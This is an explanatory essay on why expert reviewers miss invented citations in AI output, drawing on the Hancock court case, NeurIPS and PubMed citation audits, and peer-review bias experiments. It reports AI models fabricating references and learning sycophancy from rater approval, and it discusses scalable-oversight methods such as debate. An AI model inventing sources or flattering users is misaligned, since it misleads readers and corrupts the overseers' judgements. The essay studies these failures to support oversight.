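# Why experts miss fabricated support in AI output they agree with

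## What a reviewer of AI output has to check, and what can go wrong

In a review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a medical summary, legal brief, scientific manuscript or piece of software, before anyone relies on it. This person, called the reviewer or overseer, decides whether the output is good enough. People review AI output because AI systems, though more reliable than they were, still go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists legal briefs that cited nonexistent precedents among the documented failures.

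The consequences of a verdict depend on the setting. A programmer who approves AI-written code releases it to customers. A journal referee who passes a manuscript lets it into the published record, where other authors build on it. Companies that develop AI also use verdicts in training. Their main method for refining a model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it to produce outputs that human raters score highly. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the raters' errors and biases limit what this can achieve, and one known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or already think. Often a rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train and rank models, according to Hou, Daumé and colleagues' *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), and the reason for a given choice generally stays unknown,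 perhaps even to the rater.

All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell good output from bad, which gets harder as AI systems improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly judge the work of AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions, which emphasize different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on human attention, which is limited and has to cover a lot of work. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on the possibility that the system outperforms its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. A specialist may face only the first difficulty, while a layperson usually faces both.

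Researchers often describe the problem as one in which a weak but trustworthy judge has to evaluate a stronger system that nobody yet has reason to trust (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, *Confirmation Bias*). One proposed method is debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. Experimenters commonly compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn of a "dependency trap", in which people most want help from AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to know whether the help is sound. The methods remain experimental, and as of October 2026 there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using one in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

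### Is the conclusion right, and is the support real?

Reviewers have to check whether the conclusion is right and whether the support for it is real, and it is easy to confuse the two. Fabricated support is an invented source, quotation, figure or step offered as evidence for a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

Suppose a cat owner asks a chatbot whether lilies are poisonous to cats. The chatbot may correctly answer yes and cite a real veterinary study that reports kidney failure in cats that ate lilies. It may answer yes but cite a study that doesn't exist. It may wrongly answer no and accurately quote a real gardening book whose author was mistaken. Or it may answer no and cite an invented study.

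A vet would reject both wrong answers without opening a source. The correct answer with the invented study is harder to catch, because the vet already knows that lilies kill cats, sees no reason to look anything up, and approves it. The cat isn't harmed, but another vet may look for the dose in that study, and an author may copy the reference into an article. If the approval is used in training, it rewards the model for inventing the study as well as for answering correctly. Approving answers this way is also dangerous when the vet's own belief is wrong, because checking the reference is the only thing that could expose the mistake.

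Specialists can use their knowledge to judge a conclusion directly, but it gives them only indirect evidence about the support. A toxicologist still has to search for a cited article to find out whether it exists. Specialists do have some clues, because they know much of the literature and may notice an author working far from their usual subject or a figure that looks too good. But a language model can make invented support look right in many of these respects. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that write references without looking them up combine real authors' names, plausible titles and prestigious venues. A reviewer who checks only for a reasonable title and a familiar name will accept such a reference, and specialists are especially likely to recognise the names. Even reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, have missed invented references.

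A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. This problem is much older than AI. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, which put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. In most of those cases, the source did not support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. At that rate, a paper with 40 references would contain about six quotation errors, and checking only that each source exists would find none of them.

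Subject knowledge ought to help more here, and some evidence suggests that it does. Two studies used people's votes between pairs of AI answers to estimate how strongly various features of an answer were associated with winning. Among ordinary users, *Search Arena* (2025) found almost the same positive coefficient for citations that supported the text (0.29) as for irrelevant ones (0.27). *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar analysis on researchers' votes and found that supporting citations were associated with winning (0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones with losing (−0.154). The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the first 102 researchers had also had an hour's training. The models on SciArena also worked from papers that a search system had already retrieved, so the result is mainly evidence about misused sources rather than invented ones.

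People without that knowledge may trust a claim more just because it has a reference. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the replies. Participants trusted replies with citations more than replies without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. Citations raised trust even when the experimenters had picked the links at random from other people's questions, though less than relevant links did.

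Checking a citation takes time as well as knowledge of the subject. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientific reviewers and surveyed 203, all from AI and human-computer interaction. One interviewee thought that people who don't know the field well can't check 90% of citations. Among survey respondents, 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle, 63.1% named difficulty finding the relevant passage in the source, and 43.3% named unfamiliar subject matter. More experienced reviewers did not report checking a larger share of citations.

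### Why errors get through

Psychologists and engineers have described several ways a competent person can miss an error. These overlap in practice, but each should produce a different pattern of misses.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and to examine it less strictly. Edwards and Smith (1996) took it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise an argument, and *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* describes scientists accepting results that confirm a hypothesis more or less at face value while criticising contrary ones in detail. This bias would lead reviewers to miss errors in the support for conclusions they already hold, whether a person or a machine made the errors.

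Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, in a discussion of hiring software, a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow its bad advice. On this account, reviewers will miss errors even when their own knowledge contradicts the machine. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work.

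Complacency means checking a machine less often or less closely because it has usually been right. It should lead reviewers to miss errors on any subject after a long run of good output. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed it in both experts and novices, so experience doesn't guarantee protection against it. People are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors at the end of a shift and while handling several tasks, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

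The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* treats it as an effect of time on task that can occur even when the person doesn't trust the machine too much. Reviewers should therefore miss more errors late in a session, especially when prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain an error, is low.

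Readers can mistake fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, for a sign of truth. This would lead reviewers to miss errors in smooth, well-formatted passages that they would catch in clumsy ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that users similarly treat AI-written references as accurate because the surrounding text is coherent, though their survey did not measure this effect.

Confirmation bias and automation bias are the two biases people most often confuse. When an AI system agrees with the reviewer, both predict that the reviewer will accept the answer with little checking, so an experimenter who only observes these cases cannot tell which bias is at work. When the AI disagrees, a reviewer with confirmation bias will look for faults in its answer, while one with automation bias will defer to it. The difference matters for remedies, because a warning not to trust the AI may help reviewers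 who defer to it but do nothing for those who are really trusting their own judgement. Identifying the bias requires knowing what the reviewer thought beforehand. Commit-first review makes this possible by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

### What a smaller number of checks costs

Reviewers who agree with an AI's conclusion can miss fabricated support because they check less of the evidence, even if they correctly judge each piece they check.

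Take a report with 40 references, 2 of them invented, and a reviewer who looks up *m* of the 40 at random. Assume that looking up an invented reference always exposes it. The reviewer then misses both only if both lie among the 40 − *m* that nobody looked up. The chance that one of them does is (40 − *m*)/40. Given that, the chance that the other does too is (39 − *m*)/39. So the chance of missing both is

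(40 − *m*)(39 − *m*) / (40 × 39)

With four checks this comes to (36 × 35)/1,560, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of catching at least one.

| References checked | Chance of catching at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 31 | 95% |

Suppose this reviewer checks four references in a report whose conclusion seems doubtful and two in a report whose conclusion seems right. The chance of catching at least one of the two invented references falls from 19% to 10%. In every hundred such reports, checking two references instead of four lets about nine more through with both inventions undetected, even though the reviewer correctly judges every reference checked.

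Reviewers can realistically check only a few references. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and a check meant only hovering over a link to see its address. If the same rate held for individual references, a reviewer would check about four of 40. One reviewer whom Fang and colleagues interviewed said that of a hundred citations in a paper, perhaps three to five truly matter. Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect peer reviewers to verify 30 to 50 references per paper. Their team of 16 needed about a month to go through 2,530 suspect references.

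Reviewers do not choose which references to check at random. Those interviewed by Fang and colleagues tended to skip background citations, especially where the surrounding argument seemed reasonable or fitted what they already knew. If both invented references are in passages like that, four checks elsewhere will catch neither. But a specialist who is good at spotting odd references could do far better than the figures in the table. If the specialist can narrow the suspects to ten references that include both invented ones, four checks among those ten would catch at least one of them two times in three.

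Expertise could raise a reviewer's chances of catching fabricated support by helping them choose what to check, or lower those chances by making checks seem unnecessary. Finding out which effect is larger takes evidence from people doing the work, not just arithmetic. That evidence needs to show whether, and how much, expertise protects reviewers from deferring to AI output that contradicts them, and from accepting output they agree with without checking it.

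## Invented references that specialists let through

In November 2024 Jeff Hancock, a Stanford University communication professor who studies misinformation, signed an expert declaration for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, challenged a state law against deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) intended to influence an election or injure a candidate. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, was defending the law and relied on Hancock to explain the dangers of deepfakes. Two of the articles Hancock cited do not exist, and he named the wrong authors for a third, according to the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion*.

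Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes the explanation Hancock gave under oath. As best he could remember, he had typed out his points for a paragraph and added the word "cite" in brackets as a reminder to put in the source later. He pasted the points into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked for a short paragraph. In two paragraphs, the model replaced the reminder with a complete reference. Hancock then edited the declaration heavily for substance, but the reminders were gone, so he had no cue that the sources were still missing. He knew the articles he should have cited, and had co-written one of them.

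The claims were Hancock's own and GPT-4o only wrote them up, so its output could hardly have agreed with him more closely. His knowledge might still have helped him catch the invented references, because an expert has good reason to stop when he sees an unfamiliar article beside a claim he would have supported with his own paper. The plaintiffs' lawyers stressed this in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), arguing that a careful review would have turned up articles Hancock had never heard of. The attorney general's office, which had left the choice of literature to him, also missed the invented references.

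The same lawyers had exposed the problem about two weeks after the state filed the declaration. They looked up an article on deepfake videos and political attitudes, supposedly from the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics*. The journal is real, but other articles occupy the pages given. The article's DOI, a permanent link that publishers assign to each paper, led to an error page, and searches for the title found nothing. Eugene Volokh, a law professor with no part in the case, then checked the declaration's other sources and could not find a second cited article, as he reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. These checks required no knowledge of misinformation research, though they did take more than a glance at a search page. Within a week, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's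 *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024), the AI summary above Google's search results was presenting the second invented article as real.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's testimony in January 2025. She accepted that he had made an innocent mistake and did not dispute his expertise. But she wrote that citing fake sources in a document signed under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if his claims were accurate. She was particularly troubled that Hancock usually validates the references in his academic articles with software but hadn't done so this time. She did not object to his using AI for research, but suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used it and how they checked the results. Another federal court borrowed her wording in 2026 when it excluded an expert's report over several invented citations, according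 to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

Hancock stood by everything the declaration claimed and offered real articles to replace the invented ones. For the claim that people believe deepfake videos more readily than false text, he now cited an editorial he had co-written in 2021. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the editorial reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and only speculates that deepfakes could deceive more. Hancock's own summary is that people *may* be more likely to trust misleading audiovisual material than misleading words. The lawyers had an interest in reading the editorial narrowly, and the judge never had to decide who was right. The two sides could have this dispute only after Hancock replaced the invented article with a real one.

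Maxim Topaz made the check that Hancock skipped. Topaz is an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing and leads a team that develops AI for health care. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, knowing that such tools invent things, checked all his references, as he recalls in an interview in Chinese, 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026). "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. The journal's editor later queried a reference that the chatbot had added and Topaz's checks had missed. It had also got past several layers of peer review, according to CBS News.

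Topaz says he went through several rounds of revision and checking, but doesn't say when the reference appeared. If the chatbot added it during a late round of polishing, he may have carefully checked a list that didn't yet contain it. In that case he checked too early, and neither more knowledge nor more suspicion would have helped.

Newspapers report such stories because the people in them are experts, so we need counts rather than stories to know how often experts make these mistakes.

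### A hundred invented references at NeurIPS

In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, each read by three to five expert reviewers. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, later scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers for references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases. Its staff checked the flagged references and concluded that 100 of them, in 53 papers, were probably invented. Those papers were about 1% of all accepted papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references into five categories, giving each a main category for its most obvious fault and a second for another feature.

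| Category | What is wrong | Example | Main category | Second category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatar-based interaction, in a real engineering journal | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details appear together | Nine researchers who did publish together in 2020, with a false title, volume and page numbers | 27 | 3 |
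| Identifier hijacking | A real link or identifier leads to a different paper | A paper on "few-shot learning" whose working identifier opens a paper with another title and other authors | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | The entry contains unfinished template text | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but belongs to no real work | A 2023 article on the inner workings of GPT-2, credited to "Nanda, N." | 1 | 63 |

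Identifier hijacking is a main or second feature of 33 of the 100 references. A reviewer who clicks on one of these sees a real scientific paper and may well stop there. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to compare the paper's title and authors with those in the reference list, a small step that people easily skip once a link has worked.

Ansari thinks that hurried reviewers also rely on suitable titles and familiar names, which language models imitate well. Neel Nanda, for example, is a real researcher who published on closely related subjects in 2023, so someone who knows his work would find the invented article more believable than an outsider would. This is a reasonable account of how the misses could happen, but Ansari inferred it from the references alone, without asking any reviewers what they had done.

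Some of his other conclusions are weaker than they sound. He reports as a critical finding that all 100 references combined several kinds of deception, but he was the only coder and his procedure gave every reference a second category, so that result was almost inevitable. The categories also overlap. A total fabrication should have no real identifier, yet he puts an invented paper with a working identifier in that class. Some of the 100 are less serious than the word "fabricated" implies. In one, the cited paper exists, but the entry leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it and names the wrong conference. A reader could still find that paper and check whether it supports the claim.

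His data also contain only the references that got through review, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. Without knowing which inventions reviewers caught, we can't tell which kinds fool them best. Total fabrications may dominate because they are hard to spot or because language models produce more of them.

One of the invented references, to a computer vision paper that doesn't exist, may have come from someone else's preprint. Ansari found the same entry in an early version of that preprint, whose authors later corrected it. He thinks a language model learned the entry from the preprint and reproduced it. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the preprint's reference list, as people did long before AI.

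The two placeholders are the most informative cases. A reader doesn't need to know about driving benchmarks to see that "Firstname Lastname" isn't an author, and the same entry listed its web address as "to be updated". It is more likely that none of the reviewers read that line than that several read it and found it convincing.

Having several reviewers doesn't help much either if each looks up only a few references. In the earlier example of a paper with 40 references, two of them invented, suppose four reviewers each look up four references at random, without dividing the list between them. One reviewer misses both inventions about 81% of the time, so all four miss both about 0.81⁴, or 43%, of the time. Those 16 look-ups are probably far more than most papers get. Ansari found that 49 of the 53 affected papers had only one or two invented references, so reviewers usually had few to find.

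It is also possible that the reviewers never saw some of these references, because authors revise their papers between acceptance and publication, and GPTZero scanned the final versions. Its findings at ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, are better evidence of what reviewers miss because those papers were still under review. According to Ansari, GPTZero found more than 50 invented references there, some in papers with an average reviewer score of 8 out of 10.

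### How many get into the published record

GPTZero's scans cover one field, in which nearly everyone uses AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold mostly preprints, which authors post before journal review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

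At this scale nobody can check each reference by hand. A failed search is weak evidence that a reference was invented, since a real work may be missing from the databases or a program may misread its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often searches failed before AI writing tools became common and treated any later increase as invention. They searched for each title in two large databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and correct badly extracted titles, which brought the share without a match down to 1.54%. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

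Until late 2022 the share of references that still had no match stayed fairly stable. This is the baseline, and it consists of ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. From 2023 the share rose. The basic calculation is

estimated share of invented references = share without a match now − share without a match before 2023

Suppose that 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now. Then among 10,000 current references, 140 have no match, and about 40 of those are probably invented, though this method can't identify which ones.

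By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 across the four collections for 2025. Their data stopped in August, so that total includes a projection for the rest of the year.

The subtraction assumes that ordinary search failures remained as common as before. If authors began to cite more obscure reports or very new preprints after 2022, it would count some real works as inventions. But the timing and distribution of the invented references fit AI use. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44.

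Other features of the method lower the estimate. Zhao and colleagues looked only for titles that don't exist, so a real title with the wrong authors passes. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented article counts as real once enough authors have copied it. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Like the Google summary in Hancock's case, these entries could mislead even a reviewer who checks.

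Most of the increase came from papers in which a small share of the references had no match. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half grew by only 0.1 points. Reviewers might notice a bibliography that is mostly nonsense, but they are much less likely to catch one bad entry in an otherwise sound list.

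Zhao and colleagues then examined how many invented references arXiv's moderation stops. ArXiv's moderators, helped by screening software, turn away unsuitable manuscripts. In the 30,981 rejected manuscripts that the team obtained, the share of references that were probably invented was 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. But an estimated 78.8% of all invented references passed moderation. The moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, so they probably stopped the others by rejecting manuscripts that were poor in other ways.

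Journal review is a fairer test of specialists. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and traced them to their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Reviewers may not have caught all of the other 14.7%, because authors may have found some themselves or cut the passage for another reason. The top tenth of journals by impact had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth markedly more, but between those extremes the rate didn't steadily rise or fall with impact.

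After his own near miss, Topaz ran a similar audit with a stricter test. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, covered 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made freely available between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. When a reference carried an identifier, the team's software retrieved the record for that identifier and compared it with the title in the reference. After further filters removed harmless differences, the software searched four databases for the titles that still didn't match. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title, and as an ordinary error if the title existed under another identifier.

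The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate for 2025 was one paper in 458, and by the first seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. The worst example was a paper on a narrow surgical topic in which 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented, each one fitted to the topic and credited to real urologists. Review articles, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers when the audit ended.

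The two audits' estimates of how common fabricated references are differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025, or one in 370.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could detect. Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, so they could count a nonexistent article only if its reference carried a borrowed or made-up identifier. They found that their software was right about 91% of the references it flagged, but they did not estimate how many fabricated ones it missed, so their figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure covers far more kinds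 of invented reference but depends on the baseline. The audits agree that the rate rose steeply from 2024 and that most affected papers contain few invented references.

Neither audit shows that AI produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers) as possible causes. The cause makes little difference when judging reviewers, since a reviewer should catch an invented reference regardless of its source.

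These figures are also going out of date quickly. The later audit stops in February 2026, and by the end of November a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If newer tools do cite only real works, the remaining danger is that a real source doesn't support the claim, which neither audit measured.

### Does experience help?

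There is some evidence that experience helps authors avoid invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing probable inventions with others from the same field and period. They counted how many papers the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior member of the team, had published up to 2022. Last authors whose papers cited probable inventions had published 62% fewer papers than the comparison authors on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. The results were similar for authors in other positions. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of probable inventions than papers by larger teams.

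Going by these figures, specialists should miss invented references much less often than beginners. The obvious explanation is that people who know the literature notice when an article in it doesn't exist. Topaz and Hancock knew their literature roughly that well and still let invented references through, but two failures among specialists are compatible with specialists having a much lower failure rate than beginners.

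The gap could have other explanations. Younger researchers tend to take up new tools sooner, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and someone who never asks a chatbot for references can't receive an invented one. The authors who cited invented work had also increased their output by 2025 relative to the comparison authors, by a factor of 1.9 on arXiv and 3.1 on SSRN. People who write that much faster probably hand more of the work to AI and have less time to check it. Isolating the effect of knowledge would require comparing experienced and inexperienced authors who used the same tools for the same tasks, which these data don't allow.

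Authors choose their own references and ought to have read them, whereas reviewers usually get a list that someone else chose. Reviewers can't treat every unfamiliar title as suspicious, because even a specialist hasn't read everything.

Familiar names can also mislead specialists. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were less likely than real ones to name an identifiable researcher, but the researchers they did name had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

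### Did agreement cause the misses?

Reviewers seldom have the job of checking references, so the evidence doesn't show that they let these through because they liked what the papers said. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz cites reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, and concludes that verification isn't a standard part of peer review. He and Ansari both want software to check references before reviewers see a paper.

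If nobody checks references, reviewers should miss invented ones equally often whether or not they agree with a paper. If agreement matters, they should miss more in papers they agree with. Testing this requires comparing both kinds of paper, but the audits mostly cover papers that reviewers liked. The NeurIPS sample includes only accepted papers. Some ICLR papers with invented references received high scores, but without the corresponding figures for papers that scored 3 out of 10, we can't tell whether admiration made reviewers careless. The rejected manuscripts from arXiv contain more invented references, but that is evidence of the manuscripts' quality, not of how closely anyone checked their references.

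Many references also don't support a claim that a reviewer could agree or disagree with. One invented reference at NeurIPS was to an article on using language models for financial forecasting. A paper would probably cite it only as background. Reviewers tend to skip background references, and doing so isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

*Kohls v. Ellison* comes closest to a comparison, because people on both sides read the same document. Hancock and the attorney general's office wanted its conclusions to stand, and they missed both invented references. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who opposed those conclusions, found one within about two weeks. This fits confirmation bias, but opposing lawyers also have a professional duty to look for faults, whether or not they agree with the document. Volokh had no such duty and found the other invented reference, but only after the lawyers had given him a reason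 to look.

Hancock's own habits also count against agreement as the main explanation. He presumably agrees with the claims in his academic articles too, but he usually checks their references because running the software is part of his routine for writing articles. He did not follow that routine for the court declaration. Topaz distrusted the chatbot enough to check everything and still missed one reference.

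Editors can find invented references when they look for them. One queried Topaz's reference, and in March the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a professor, about an invented citation involving her own work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Such cases cannot show whether the same editor would have checked a paper with a more welcome conclusion less carefully. Testing that requires an experiment in which referees receive manuscripts that are identical, faults included, except for the direction of the results.

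## Journal referees who missed errors in results they favoured

Referees had already taken such a test in the 1970s, though the fault in their manuscripts was accidental. For the experiment in *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) picked 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists used rewards to change how people act, for example by giving pupils prizes for good classroom work. Other psychologists had begun to argue that prizes backfire, because a child rewarded for solving puzzles may lose interest in them once the prizes stop, but almost all behaviourists denied this.

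Mahoney invented a study of the dispute in which preschool children had puzzles and books to play with. For four weeks, one group also earned toys by solving more puzzles, another went on playing without prizes, and a control group had neither puzzles nor books. After a six-week break, all the children got both activities back, without prizes. In one version of the manuscript, the children who had earned prizes now did better than those who had played without them, as a behaviourist would hope. Mahoney made the unwelcome version by swapping the labels and data of those two groups, and kept the introduction, methods and reference list the same.

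Of the remaining three versions, one stopped after the methods section and two reported ambiguous results. The discussion in one of those two argued that the prizes had done no harm, and the discussion in the other argued that they had. Each referee read one version, and 67 sent in reviews. The scores below run from 0 to 6.

| Version | Reviews | Methodology | Recommendation to publish | Referees who noticed the impossible number |
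|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Referees scored identical methods 4.2 when the results suited behaviourists and 2.4 when they didn't. One referee who saw the favourable results wrote, "I find little to criticize." Another, who saw the unfavourable results, said the paper had so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin.

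The impossible number was a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which can't be done evenly, and the results table listed twelve children. Referees didn't need to know anything about behaviourism to notice the contradiction, but only 3 of the 12 who read welcome results pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones.

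The referees weren't careless. One worked out a statistical analysis of the invented data by hand, and another wrote a review of almost 2,000 words. Of the 57 who answered a questionnaire afterwards, only 4 had been somewhat suspicious that the study was made up.

These groups are small, however, and if one more referee of the welcome version had noticed the error, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The mixed versions also fit the pattern badly. Referees who read the unwelcome discussion noticed the error less often than those who read the welcome one, although both groups disliked the manuscript. Perhaps they found enough to object to in the ambiguous data and stopped there, or perhaps the difference is noise.

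It is also hard to tell whether welcome results made referees less careful than usual or unwelcome results made them more careful. The referees who saw no results don't provide a fair comparison, because they never saw the table of twelve children and so had only one clue where the others had two. Mahoney suggested hiding results from referees as a possible remedy for the bias, but doubted that they would agree on the methods even then. Agreement between his own referees on methodology was 0.03, where 1 is perfect, though they had predicted 0.69. He also warned that referees who do agree may just share a prejudice, so sending a paper to four behaviourists instead of one wouldn't necessarily make the review fairer.

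Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs about rewards from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 participants state a belief about a study's outcome before reading the report. Participants rated the methodology more highly when the report confirmed their belief. This supports Mahoney's reading of the referees' scores, but it doesn't show that participants overlooked more errors in those reports.

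### A positive result is not always a welcome one

In 2010, Emerson, Leopold and colleagues published a larger trial, run at two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. This time they planted the errors. Their manuscript described an invented trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacement or spinal surgery. All the patients got a dose before surgery, and half were also to get antibiotics for the next 24 hours. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, one version of the manuscript reported an advantage for one of the treatments and the other found no clear difference. Both contained the same five errors in the same places.

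The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript within a year, but not which one. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53). Publication was recommended by 97.3% of reviewers for the positive version and 80.0% for the other. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a short summary from an association of science editors, treats all three differences as forms of the same bias.

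Out of five errors, these averages mean that reviewers caught 8% in the positive version and 17% in the other. A positive result roughly halved the share of errors they caught, but reviewers of the other version still missed more than four in five.

The experiment is weaker evidence about agreement than it may seem, because a positive result, meaning one that finds a difference, is not necessarily one the reader agrees with. A surgeon who already thought the extra day of antibiotics was pointless would have been glad to read that it made no difference. Leopold chose the topic because surgeons were still debating which treatment to use and either answer could affect patient care. He did not sort the reviewers by opinion, so they may have preferred the positive version just because it reported a definite finding.

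Reviewers also have legitimate reasons to look harder at a study that finds no difference. It may have had too few patients to detect one, or measured the outcome badly, and a reviewer who checks the methods for these problems will come across other mistakes.

Mahoney's experiment avoids this difficulty. Both of his clear-cut versions reported a difference between the groups, so a preference for clear results can't explain why referees preferred one to the other. But it might explain why they gave both mixed versions such poor recommendations, regardless of what the discussion concluded. Referees seem to prefer clear results and results they agree with, and either preference could make them less careful.

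Reviewers' preference for clear results may also be fairly small in some settings. Elson, Huff and Utz slipped a dummy abstract among the real submissions to a 2015 psychology conference, and 127 reviewers rated a version with either a statistically significant result or a nonsignificant one. The significant version scored about one point higher out of ten. The researchers doubted that this was enough to change acceptance rates noticeably, according to *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* by Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who was the conference's keynote speaker. Neuroskeptic adds that the organisers were unusually alert to the problem. Reviewers also had only 300 words to judge. The study gives a reason to expect smaller effects on scores than Mahoney found, but it provides little evidence about how many mistakes reviewers overlook, because it measured their ratings rather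 than their success in finding errors.

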